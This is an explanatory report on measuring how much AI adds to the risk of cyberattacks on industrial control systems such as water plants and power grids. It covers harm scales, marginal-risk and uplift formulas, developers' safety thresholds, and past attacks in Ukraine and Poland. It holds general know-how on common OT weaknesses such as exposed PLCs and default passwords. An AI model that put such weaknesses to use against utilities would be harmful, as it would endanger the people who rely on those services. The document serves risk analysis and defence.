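# How much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks on vulnerable critical infrastructure

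## Industrial control systems and how attacks on them cause harm

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to the information technology (IT) used in offices. It runs power stations, waterworks, pipelines, railways and factories. A fault in OT can cut off electricity or drinking water, and much of the equipment is old and poorly protected. Attackers disrupted such facilities before AI could help them. Judging how much AI adds to the danger requires some knowledge of how these systems work, because a break-in at a utility often does no physical harm.

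### A small water plant

A town of a few thousand people might pump its water from a well, add chlorine and store the water in a tower. The OT that runs a particular process like this is called an industrial control system (ICS). *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), explains that the core of an ICS is a loop of sensor, controller and actuator. In the town's system, a sensor in the tower measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that directly operates pumps, valves, breakers or motors. The PLC compares the reading with limits that an engineer has set. It automatically starts the well pump when the level falls below the lower limit and stops it when the level reaches the upper limit. A second loop matches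 the chlorine dose to the flow.

PLCs in real water plants do much the same work. They fill tanks, adjust chemical doses to the flow of water, collect data for monthly reports to regulators and raise alarms, according to *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

The town's operators follow all this on a screen, which shows the tower level and lets them change the limits or start a pump. Since nobody is in the plant at night, an operator at home or the contractor who installed the system can also check on it through a remote connection, perhaps a cellular modem. A careful utility protects that connection with a secure gateway, but some utilities, through carelessness or lack of money, leave the PLC open to the public internet. The PLC is then an exposed device, which anyone online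 can reach and perhaps only a password protects.

### The boundary between office and plant

The town also has an office network for email, billing and web browsing. Stouffer and colleagues advise utilities to separate it from the plant network with firewalls and a buffer zone, so that no traffic passes directly between the two. They also advise separate accounts, so that a password stolen from a billing clerk doesn't work on the plant network. A stricter option is a one-way gateway, which sends plant readings to the office but lets no data back in.

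An intruder who has taken over the office network can therefore read the town's email, copy its customer records and perhaps lock every computer in the building, but still be unable to control the pumps. A physical effect is a change in the real process, such as lost water pressure or a power cut. To cause one deliberately from the office network, the intruder must cross the boundary, understand what the equipment beyond it does, and overcome any physical limits and safeguards at the plant.

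In practice, plants are often connected to outside networks because managers want production figures and suppliers want remote access. Many operators still rely on an "air gap", a complete separation of the plant from outside networks. But Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester quoted in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, said that the vast majority of plants have not had one for a long time.

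An attack can stop production without reaching the plant's control systems, because a company that has lost its office systems may halt the plant as a precaution. Dale Peterson, a specialist in industrial security, cites a count of 76 cyberattacks with physical consequences in 2024. Of these, 66 stemmed from ransomware (software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays) or some other incident on the IT side. Many of the other 10 hit small water utilities with equipment directly on the internet. A well-guarded office network would not have protected these utilities, because outsiders could reach the exposed equipment without going through the office.

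### Why old equipment stays in service

A legacy weakness is a known, long-standing flaw, such as an unchanged default password, an unpatched controller or a missing barrier between office and plant networks. CISA's *Secure by Demand*, a guide to choosing OT products, lists weak authentication, known software flaws, limited logging, insecure default settings and insecure old protocols as common problems. These weaknesses persist for reasons that seem sensible to plant operators.

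Office computers last three to five years, whereas Stouffer and colleagues put the usual life of OT components at 10 to 15 years, and some systems run for more than 20. A PLC that the town bought in 2010 may well still be filling the tower in 2030. Long before then, the manufacturer may have stopped selling it and therefore stopped issuing security patches. Attackers routinely target such devices, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a joint notice from the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Many old controllers also lack the memory and computing power for modern protections, so it may be impossible to add these protections later.

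Where a patch does exist, installing it can mean stopping the process. Both the supplier and the operator have to test the update first, and the plant has to schedule the outage days or weeks ahead. Sometimes it also has to revalidate the whole system afterwards. The town can shut off its well pump for an hour while the tower is full, but a refinery that runs around the clock has no idle time for updates.

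Ordinary patches can't fix some flaws. Controllers and operator screens exchange messages using protocols, many of the older of which include no authentication, so there is no check on who sent a message. Engineers designed this equipment decades ago for physically isolated networks, as Control Design's *Beyond the air gap* recounts, and utilities later connected it to cellular modems and cloud services. The main protection for equipment that uses these protocols is to keep unauthorized users off the network.

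Secure versions of these protocols have existed since the early 2000s. CISA interviewed operators in five sectors, including water and energy, to find out why so few had adopted them, and Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises the answers. Upgrading a component could cost as much as its original price, sometimes with licence fees on top. Operators also worried about delay, because one standard for electrical equipment requires certain protection messages to arrive within 3 milliseconds, and a slow processor might not finish a cryptographic check in that time. They also feared that an expired digital certificate might cause a device to drop a safety message. A plant manager who has never seen a cyberattack may reasonably think the security upgrade is more likely to cause an outage than an attack is.

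Small utilities often have nobody to weigh such choices. The United States has 152,000 public water systems, and they often lack defences against attackers, according to experts in CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. Outside contractors may do the set-up. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* lists system integrators, service providers and manufacturers' default settings as sources of misconfiguration. A contractor that repeats an insecure set-up can leave many plants with the same weakness. The FBI and EPA noted similar third-party network set-ups across several victims of the attacks on US water utilities in July 2026.

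### A scale of harm

News reports use "attack" for anything from a stolen spreadsheet to a blackout. The scale below separates five kinds of harm by the extent of their physical effects.

| Level | Harm | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data theft | Intruders copy customer records or plant drawings, or lock office computers. The process itself keeps running under its operators' control. |
| 2 | Loss of view or control | Operators face a blank or false screen, or their commands no longer reach the equipment. |
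| 3 | Local physical effect | Pressure drops, a tank overflows or power fails at one plant or in one town. |
| 4 | Damaged equipment | A pump, motor or transformer breaks, and service may have to wait for a replacement. |
| 5 | Regional outage | Power or another vital service fails across a region, and whatever depends on it begins to fail too. |

In a Level 2 incident in July 2026, Alpena Township in Michigan lost remote monitoring of its water and sewer systems, but both services continued (DysruptionHub, *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack*). Other utilities in that wave told the FBI that they had lost pressure and had flooding, which counts as Level 3. A screen showing false readings is more dangerous than a blank one, because it can hide a change in the process or lead operators to take a harmful action themselves.

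Level 4 differs from Level 3 mainly in how long recovery takes. Operators can often undo a local physical effect by restoring the right settings, but a broken machine needs parts, and Stouffer and colleagues warn that some OT-controlled equipment is costly and hard to replace. Whether an attack reaches Level 5 depends on how one failure spreads. In an example from Stouffer and colleagues, a power company loses the communications network it uses to supervise its transmission lines, which takes a large generator offline. The imbalance spreads across the grid and causes a blackout that affects refineries, pipelines and water treatment.

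The levels rank the kind of harm and leave out its amount. Peterson (2026), in *reducing ot incident impact inflation*, describes a score that tries to capture the amount. People who work in OT rate an incident from 1 to 10 on severity, on reach and on duration, and the score is the product of the three divided by 100:

Score = (severity × reach × duration) / 100

By this measure of harm to society, the water tank overflow in Muleshoe, Texas, scores 0.0. It prompted a congressional hearing, but it spilled only about as much water as a couple of residential swimming pools hold. The 2015 attack that cut power in Ukraine scores 2.9. The Colonial Pipeline incident scores higher, at 3.9, even though the attack never touched the pipeline's controls. Ransomware on the US fuel company's office computers led the company to shut the pipeline itself.

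But because the score multiplies severity, reach and duration, a lethal poisoning in one small town could rank close to the spilled tank. With the highest severity of 10, a reach of 1 and a duration of 2, it would score 10 × 1 × 2 / 100 = 0.2. Peterson intends the score as a quick guide for the public and the press, and it works for that purpose, but an estimate of risk has to keep the kind of harm separate from its reach and duration.

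### What stands between access and harm

An intruder who gets into the town's plant and orders a dangerous dose of a chemical may still fail to harm anyone. Peterson (2026), in *solving the what is the threat to ot systems problem*, treats the reported hack of a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, as a hypothetical in which someone raises the setting for lye, a caustic chemical used in water treatment, more than a hundredfold. Any one of several barriers would prevent the poisoning if it held. The pump may be too small to deliver the dose, or the tank may not hold enough lye. A separate acidity sensor that the intruder can't reach may shut the pump off, or a worker may catch the change in a routine water test. The PLC may also reject values outside a sensible range, although Peterson warns that this check is weaker than it looks if the intruder can alter the PLC's program.

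Hazardous sites such as chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities typically add a deliberate barrier called a safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches, and it brings the process to a safe state when a reading passes a set threshold. Engineers traditionally kept it entirely separate from the ordinary controls so that a failure in one could not disable the other. Some newer designs let the two communicate, which is convenient for operators but makes the systems less independent. The town's water plant is more likely to depend on simpler devices, such as a mechanical relief valve that opens at a given pressure whatever the computers are doing, or a dial gauge that shows the true pressure even when the screen does not.

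Manual operation is the other main limit on harm. If the PLC fails, an operator can drive to the well, read the gauge and work the pump by hand. When attackers reached one of a US water authority's PLCs in 2023, the authority took the system offline and switched to manual operation, and CISA knew of no risk to the town's drinking water. The FBI and EPA found that the damage in the July 2026 attacks depended partly on what the affected PLC did and whether the utility could switch to manual operation.

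Running a system by hand is slow and takes people, practice and travel to remote sites. A water tower holds a reserve that gives a small crew time to respond. Some other processes need corrections faster than any person can make them, and Stouffer and colleagues note that these depend on automatic control. Manual operation may therefore do little to protect a process that has to respond in milliseconds, even though it works well for a town's water.

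Peterson observes that experts announce a sharp rise in the threat to OT every year, yet the actual impact remains tiny. TechTarget cites a count by the security company Waterfall of 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025. But Peterson, like most people with experience of these plants, believes that an intruder with administrator rights inside OT could cause medium to catastrophic consequences at most sites. Actual harm could still be rare if few intruders get that far, or if those who do lack the skill or the wish to cause damage. To find out, Peterson wants security companies to publish counts of near misses, meaning incidents that would have ended badly if the attacker had been able and willing to do harm.

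AI most directly affects the skill an attacker needs. Katell Thielemann of the research firm Gartner told TechTarget that AI can take in technical drawings and process manuals from public sources, so anyone determined enough could learn how a plant's control loops work. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI and infrastructure security, expect cheaper attacks, more attackers and less time for defenders to respond. But AI doesn't change how much lye the town's pump can deliver. The default passwords were also there before AI, and intruders can already break into many of these systems without it.

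## Stating exactly what is to be estimated

Any estimate of how much AI helps attackers must first specify five things: the attacker, the target, the effect, the period, and the situation used for comparison. AI helps a student who uses a chatbot to understand a pump manual, and it also helps a military unit that saves an afternoon's work, but the consequences for a town's water supply may be very different.

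### Attacker, target, effect and period

AI help is most useful to attackers who lack skill. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the research organisation SaferAI, sorts attackers on a scale from hobbyists to the most cyber-capable states. An AI model that explains how a control loop works might make a hobbyist dangerous to a small plant. A state team that already employs control engineers would learn little from it, although the team might work faster.

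Targets differ just as much, since an attack is more likely to succeed against a PLC with a default password than against a well-guarded substation. Murray and colleagues combine types of attacker, target and attack into 560 possible scenarios. They discard the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military sites, and model a few that represent the rest. They prefer scenarios with historical precedent and admit that this biases the selection against wholly new kinds of attack.

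The estimate has to be for one level on the scale of harm, because AI could multiply data thefts without affecting water pressure. Murray and colleagues use a period of one year. An estimate for the next decade would mostly be a forecast of how AI and defences will develop.

Few developers are this specific. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) states that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

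One question that can be answered is how many more times hobbyists would cut a US town's water supply through an exposed PLC in 2027 with today's public AI models than with no AI at all.

### The origin of the marginal-risk approach

The last part of that question, the comparison, comes from a dispute about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Critics feared that criminals would misuse them, and defenders replied that criminals had other tools already. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed to settle such disputes by estimating marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Their framework has six steps:

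1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They also worked through a cybersecurity example, the automated search for software flaws. Attackers had long used automated tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools to find and patch flaws first. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case of malicious users succeeding with an open model, so they judged the marginal risk low. They added that writing malicious software was a different threat and needed its own analysis.

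That judgement dates from February 2024, before the best-known incidents of attackers using AI. It also depended on defenders keeping better access to the tools and investing in using them. A software company that patches every week may meet this condition, but a water plant whose controller no longer receives patches can't fix the flaws that its tools find there. The judgement therefore doesn't apply to OT.

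### Choosing the comparison

Marginal risk is the difference in risk between two scenarios, and uplift is the corresponding ratio, so both depend on which scenarios the analyst compares. Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers would cause 100 local water outages this year without any AI, 150 with the models that were public in January, and 180 with everything released since then as well. If one particular new model had never appeared, they would have used its rivals and caused 178. The marginal risk is then 80 outages for all AI, 30 for the models released since January, and 2 for the one new model, and each is a correct answer to the question of what AI adds.

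| Comparison | Outages a year | Marginal risk | Uplift | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 against 180 | 80 | 1.8 | Everything AI adds |
| AI already public in January | 150 against 180 | 30 | 1.2 | What this year's models add together |
| All models except one | 178 against 180 | 2 | 1.01 | What one release adds |

The numbers of outages that single models add don't sum to the number that all the models add together. If five similar models came out during the year and together added 30 outages, each would appear to add only about 2, for a sum of 10, because attackers could have used the other four instead.

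A capable open-weight model makes this effect permanent. The developer of a closed model can block a user or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Once released, the open-weight model becomes part of the "already public" baseline. A closed model of similar ability then adds little risk, and its safeguards prevent less harm, because attackers have a substitute. The total risk AI has added relative to the no-AI baseline is still as large as before.

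By this reasoning, a new open-weight model that only offers capabilities that are already cheap and available adds minimal risk, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends only light measures for models well below the frontier. It also cautions that a comparison on release day does not show how much harm a model could cause later. Users can retrain an open-weight model, and the developer usually can't see what they do with it.

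*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon refer, explicitly or implicitly, to comparing the company's models with those of competitors. This could mean that a company relaxes its safeguards once a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. A sensible argument for doing so is that safeguards take time and money, and achieve little if attackers can use the rival's model instead.

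Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make the comparison reliably. A company would have to know that the rival's model was as capable as its own and less well protected, yet Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a danger threshold. Attackers might also combine two models to do what neither could do alone. Ten successive releases that each raised risk by 4 percent would together raise it by 48 percent, even if none of them caused alarm. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

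*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily let the overall risk from AI grow exponentially, and says that open-weight releases in particular should not depend on such comparisons. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a further problem, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether their baseline includes existing AI, and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

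A utility has to withstand attackers who use any model they can get, so the risk AI adds to infrastructure should be measured against a world without AI. Comparing against a world that has all the other models helps a developer decide whether to release one more. Either baseline has to describe the same year as the risk being measured. Comparing 2026 with 2022 would attribute to AI every other change in between, such as a new war or a rise in the number of exposed devices.

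### The formula

Murray and colleagues calculate risk from how often attackers start an attack, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm a success does. They split the first of these into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. This gives:

R = N × f × p × D

R is the expected harm per year, N the number of attackers, f the number of attempts per attacker per year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D the average damage per success. Murray and colleagues measure damage in dollars, but for a water supply it could be the number of people affected times the days without water. With the subscript 0 for the baseline and 1 for the situation with AI:

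Uplift = R₁ / R₀ = (N₁/N₀) × (f₁/f₀) × (p₁/p₀) × (D₁/D₀)

Marginal risk = R₁ − R₀ = R₀ × (uplift − 1)

The factors are multiplied together, so if AI doubles both the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, the risk quadruples, even though no single attack is more likely to work.

Uplift is often easier to estimate than marginal risk. For example, if AI doesn't change D, the damage per success, then D cancels out of the ratio and needs no estimate. But the same ratio can mean very different amounts of harm, depending on the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Decisions about spending or safeguards therefore need the marginal risk, which requires an estimate of the baseline.

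The formula makes at least two simplifications. First, it treats all attackers as alike, but AI may draw in novices whose attempts fail more often, so that N rises while the average p falls. Second, it ignores that more people may try as success becomes more likely, an omission Murray and colleagues acknowledge. An analyst can reduce the first problem by calculating R separately for each group of attackers and each type of plant, then adding the results.

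An average also doesn't show how much of the harm comes from rare disasters. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total when a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling those events separately. This warning applies to grid-scale sabotage, a deliberate attack that cuts power across a region or country.

Even a rough calculation is useful because we can check it against what happens. If a model predicted a tenfold rise in yearly damage and consistent records showed no rise, Murray and colleagues would count that as significant evidence against the model. Nobody can test a prediction of "significantly" more damage in the same way.

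### The ceiling on success

A probability can't exceed 1. Whatever AI does, p₁ is at most 1, and dividing by p₀ gives:

p₁ / p₀ ≤ 1 / p₀

Suppose 80 percent of attempts to enter PLCs with a default password already succeed. Even a perfect AI assistant could raise that rate by a factor of at most 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. To save effort, Murray and colleagues don't estimate uplift for any step that succeeds more than 85 percent of the time without AI, where the maximum factor is below 1.18.

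How much AI could add to the risk depends on what counts as success. Getting into the controller may be only the first step towards a physical effect, and the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. If only one intruder in ten knows how to make the town lose pressure, AI could in principle raise the chance of success at that step tenfold, however easy it was to get in. Easy entry tightly limits what AI can add to the whole attack only where getting in is nearly all an attacker has to do, for instance where almost any careless change to the settings would stop the pumps.

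Physical safeguards further limit how much AI can increase p. If a mechanical relief valve or an undersized pump would defeat 60 percent of attempts whatever the intruder did, p could never exceed 0.4. An attack that succeeded 20 percent of the time before AI could then become at most twice as likely to succeed, compared with five times as likely without the safeguards.

So for a plant that is already easy to attack, most of any large uplift has to come from more attackers, more attempts or new targets. Each successful attack could also do more damage, although the size of the tank and the pump limits how much.

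At a well-defended plant, the ceiling on uplift is so high that it hardly matters. If one attempt in a million succeeds without AI, AI that raised the chance to one in ten thousand would produce an uplift of 100, but nearly all attempts would still fail. Whether the added risk is small depends on the number of attempts and the damage from a success. The added risk is probably small for a brief local outage, but a nationwide blackout might do enough damage to make even a one-in-ten-thousand chance important.

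### Success, volume and reach

AI can increase risk by making each attempt more likely to work, by increasing the number of attempts, or by letting attackers reach new targets. Murray and colleagues use a similar division into capability, throughput and novelty, which they take from an earlier study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

Uplift in success raises p, as when a novice who would have given up at an unfamiliar control screen gets an explanation and carries on. Uplift in volume raises N or f. For example, the same novice, or a hundred others, can try many plants in the time it used to take to try one, even if each attempt is as crude as before.

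The volume of attacks is also limited. There are only so many exposed plants, and a utility that takes its controller off the internet after one attack is no longer exposed to other attackers. Making attacks easier doesn't give anyone a motive to flood a small town.

Reach concerns plants that contributed nothing to the baseline. For example, an attacker might have ignored a factory because its unusual controller would have taken weeks to study, but AI that digests the manuals could make the effort worthwhile. Murray and colleagues suggest that AI could also let attackers overcome defences that were once sufficient, perhaps including those of electrical grids, by attacking faster and more widely. Uplift is undefined where the baseline was zero, because calculating it means dividing by the baseline, so the analyst has to report the marginal risk instead.

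Each kind of uplift needs its own evidence. A laboratory test in which an AI model attacks a simulated plant is mainly evidence about p, and poor performance by the model would not rule out a large increase in crude attacks on easier targets. Counts of real incidents depend on the volume of attacks, but also on wars, new software flaws and better reporting.

### "Material uplift" in company policies

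AI developers have to make a version of this judgement whenever they release a model. Many publish safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the frameworks' wording on cyberattacks. Amazon's critical threshold is "material uplift", beyond what other public research or tools offer, that would enable a moderately skilled attacker to discover valuable new flaws and automate their use. Microsoft refers to "meaningful uplift" in the ability of low- to medium-skilled attackers to carry out highly disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure. Google's phrase is "sufficient uplift".

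None of these phrases comes with a number. A reader can't tell whether a 10 percent rise in successful attacks would be material, or only a tenfold rise. Jackson and colleagues object that such words are open to subjective interpretation and let the threshold shift as models improve. They also criticise the unclear baselines, and warn that comparing new models with earlier AI can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal.

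Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reached a similar conclusion after scoring twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight of the twelve scored 10 percent or less on quantitative thresholds for dangerous capabilities. No company stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, so outsiders have no figure for R to check a decision against.

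These scores measure published promises against a deliberately demanding standard, and a company may do better in private than its promises suggest. SaferAI, which produced the assessment, also developed the quantitative method of Murray and colleagues, so it is not neutral about the value of numbers. Some policies have changed since the assessment, including Anthropic's, which was updated in February 2026. Readers can still easily confirm from the policies' wording that the numbers are missing.

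Some companies have shown that risk thresholds can be expressed as numbers. The coding company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost to a malicious expert of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI's first framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled productivity on key cyber tasks. The company later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. Stelling and colleagues record that Google DeepMind likewise replaced two cyber thresholds that had quantitative benchmarks with a single general definition.

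Even Magic's figure would need converting before it could go into the formula, because a tenfold cut in cost raises the number of attacks only if cost was holding attackers back. The cut saves little for an attacker who already has a free scanning tool and a list of default passwords.

Most company thresholds also concern much larger disasters than a failure at one waterworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, the frameworks typically focus on a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks. xAI defines a catastrophic event as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Lost pressure and flooding at small water utilities, like those of July 2026, fall far short of both definitions. A model could double the yearly number of such attacks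 without causing harm that meets either one.

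## Setting a baseline from past attacks on power systems and plants

In the formula, R₀ is the yearly harm to expect from attackers without AI, and past attacks are the main evidence for it. Attacks up to October 2022 came before ChatGPT, so none of them involved chatbots like it, but those attacks reflect the attackers and defences of their time. Later attacks reflect the present better, though some of the attackers may have used AI. For each case, an analyst can note who attacked, how long they prepared, what physical effect the attack had, how long the effect lasted, how many people it affected and what limited the harm.

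### Three power cuts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, intruders took remote control of circuit breakers at three regional Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* says the US government attributes the attack to Russian state hackers. The intruders also wiped computers and disabled communications equipment, apparently to slow the repair. Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours.

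*The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer's study of five Russian cyber operations against Ukraine, identifies the attackers as Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. Sandworm prepared for 19 months, taking about five to get from its first deceptive emails to the control systems and another 14 to learn how to operate them. All the affected companies discovered the intrusion months before the power cut, but none acted on it. A competent response might have prevented the power cut.

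The outage affected less than 1 percent of Ukraine's population. E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information, rates the effect on the power system as low but notes that the affected companies probably saw it as critical. The details are less certain than the many retellings suggest, because the US team that travelled to Ukraine relied on interviews with staff and could not independently review the technical evidence.

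Sandworm attacked Ukraine's grid again just before midnight on 17 December 2016, this time at a substation near Kyiv. The grid lost 202.9 megawatts for 75 minutes. Maschmeyer equates this with the average consumption of about 600,000 Ukrainian households, but nobody has published a count of the people who lost power. The attackers had built software that could in theory damage equipment and, if used against several sites at once, cause outages of a few days. The most dangerous part failed because they made a basic error in addressing the devices. The operators had also learned from the 2015 attack and quickly switched to manual control.

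Maschmeyer puts the preparation for this attack at 31 months. That period appears to start with the same emails in May 2014, so the second attack took about 12 more months of work. Averaging 19 and 31 would count the first 19 months twice.

The third power cut came on 10 October 2022, during a wave of Russian missile strikes. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) describe their company Mandiant's investigation in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*. Sandworm was inside the victim's network by June and may have taken as little as two months to develop the part of the attack that affected the substations. It misused an old version of the victim's own control software, which the manufacturer no longer supported. Mandiant did not publish the number of customers affected or the duration of the power cut, but SC Magazine's *Ukraine's power grid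 targeted by Sandworm hackers last year* gives the duration as less than a day.

To estimate an attack's chance of success, an analyst needs to count failed attempts, which a list of outages omits, as well as Sandworm's three successes. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from a US programme that studies early signs of attacks on operational technology (OT), covers one such failure, an attempt to black out part of Ukraine in April 2022.

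### Poland in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturing company. News reports such as Newsday's mention plants that supply heat to almost 500,000 customers, but none of those customers lost heat. An analyst who entered that figure as the number of customers affected would greatly inflate the baseline.

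At the farms, the attackers destroyed or disabled control and communications devices, many of which still had default passwords. The grid operators lost remote contact with the farms, but the turbines and panels kept generating. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, the attackers had enough access to threaten generation at these sites, though losing all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid. The attackers failed to get into operators' computers on some farms where these had non-standard passwords, and did no damage there.

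The larger heat and power plant supplies nearly half a million customers. Intruders had been active in its network since March 2025 and had looked for industrial control systems, although CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group was responsible throughout. On 29 December, attackers launched a program that destroys data. Security software halted it on more than 100 machines, and a second attempt the same day also failed.

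CERT Polska found signs of AI-written code only in the data-destroying program used at the manufacturing company. It concluded that a language model had probably generated one function, which differed in style from the rest and contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. The function was apparently meant to save time by overwriting only parts of each file, but it was much slower than overwriting the whole file. CERT Polska reported no such signs in the program that the attackers used at the large heat plant and on some of the farms' computers. These findings are weak evidence that AI added to the harm. The attackers could still have used AI to read manuals or plan, since that would leave no trace in the victims' computers.

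The Polish attacks stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* disclosed this in August 2026, after seven months in which the attacks seemed to have had no effect on production. The weaknesses included a default password and a private mobile network in which devices at different energy sites could reach one another. Operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups while the attackers were still in the network. The outage was short, and no customers lost heat or electricity.

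The first recorded search of that mobile network came 11 days before the attack. The attackers had been preparing for longer than that, because they must already have broken into a wind farm to reach the network.

CERT Polska linked the attackers' infrastructure to a known group. Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* associates that group with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Some companies suspect Sandworm instead. The dispute matters little for a baseline, since either group would be in the same class of attacker as those in the Ukrainian cases.

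| Attack | Preparation | Physical effect | Duration | People who lost service | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 19 months | Power cut at three companies | Up to 6 hours | About 225,000 customers | Manual control |
| Ukraine, 2016 | 31 months, overlapping with 2015 | Power cut near Kyiv | 75 minutes | No count | Attackers' error, manual control |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | At least 4 months | Power cut in one city | Less than a day | No count | Unknown |
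| Poland, wind and solar farms | At least 3 weeks | None (remote contact lost) | – | None | Farms could run without remote contact |
| Poland, larger heat plant | About 9 months, if one group | None | – | None | Security software |
| Poland, smaller heat plant | At least 11 days | Turbine and water treatment stopped | Short | None | Quick response, backups |

### The effort behind precise physical damage

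Stuxnet helps to show how much effort it takes to do more than switch something off. This malicious software, which investigators discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear enrichment plant. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, attributes it to US and Israeli intelligence. Stuxnet took five years to develop, and it still spread far beyond the plant, which is how a Belarusian antivirus company came across it.

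The 2017 Triton attack targeted the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The attackers, whom the US government later linked to a Russian state research institute, spent almost a year in the company's networks before they reached the safety system. They then appear to have triggered a shutdown by mistake, and the plant stopped safely. Control of the safety system might eventually have let them cause an explosion or a toxic release, but nobody outside the group knows whether they intended to. The attackers had far more time and expertise than a criminal gang normally has.

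### From cases to a yearly figure

The Ukrainian outages allow a rough calculation of R₀ for power cuts, with customer-hours as the unit of harm. The 2015 attack cost at most 225,000 × 6 = 1.35 million customer-hours. If the Kyiv outage really affected 600,000 households, it cost 600,000 × 1.25 = 750,000. Over the 11 years from 2015 to 2025, that makes:

(1,350,000 + 750,000) / 11 ≈ 190,000 customer-hours a year

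The calculation leaves out the October 2022 attack because nobody has published its outage figures. If that attack had cut off power for 12 hours to as many customers as the 2015 attack did, it would have added 2.7 million customer-hours and more than doubled the yearly figure.

All three outages happened in Ukraine, which was in conflict with Russia, so the average is far too low for Ukraine and probably too high for most other countries. The set includes no US cases, so a US utility that wants a baseline for deliberate blackouts has to judge how closely its situation resembles Ukraine's. That judgement will affect the result more than refining the arithmetic.

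### What the yearly counts include

Broader counts include more cases, but they mix very different kinds of attack. The best-known count comes from Waterfall, which sells OT security equipment, and ICS STRIVE, a database of industrial incidents. The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) recorded 57 attacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, down from 76 in 2024.

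The count includes an attack only if it was deliberate, appears in public sources and had a physical consequence, such as a production delay, damaged equipment or an injury. The attack must also have affected manufacturing, building automation, heavy industry, transport or other industrial infrastructure, which excludes hospitals, telephone networks and shops. An attack that stopped production counts even if it never touched operational technology (OT). The 2025 total also includes a container ship that ran aground because its satellite navigation was jammed, and a US military operation against Iranian air defences. Only seven of the 57 attacks hit oil and gas, water, electric power, or metals and mining.

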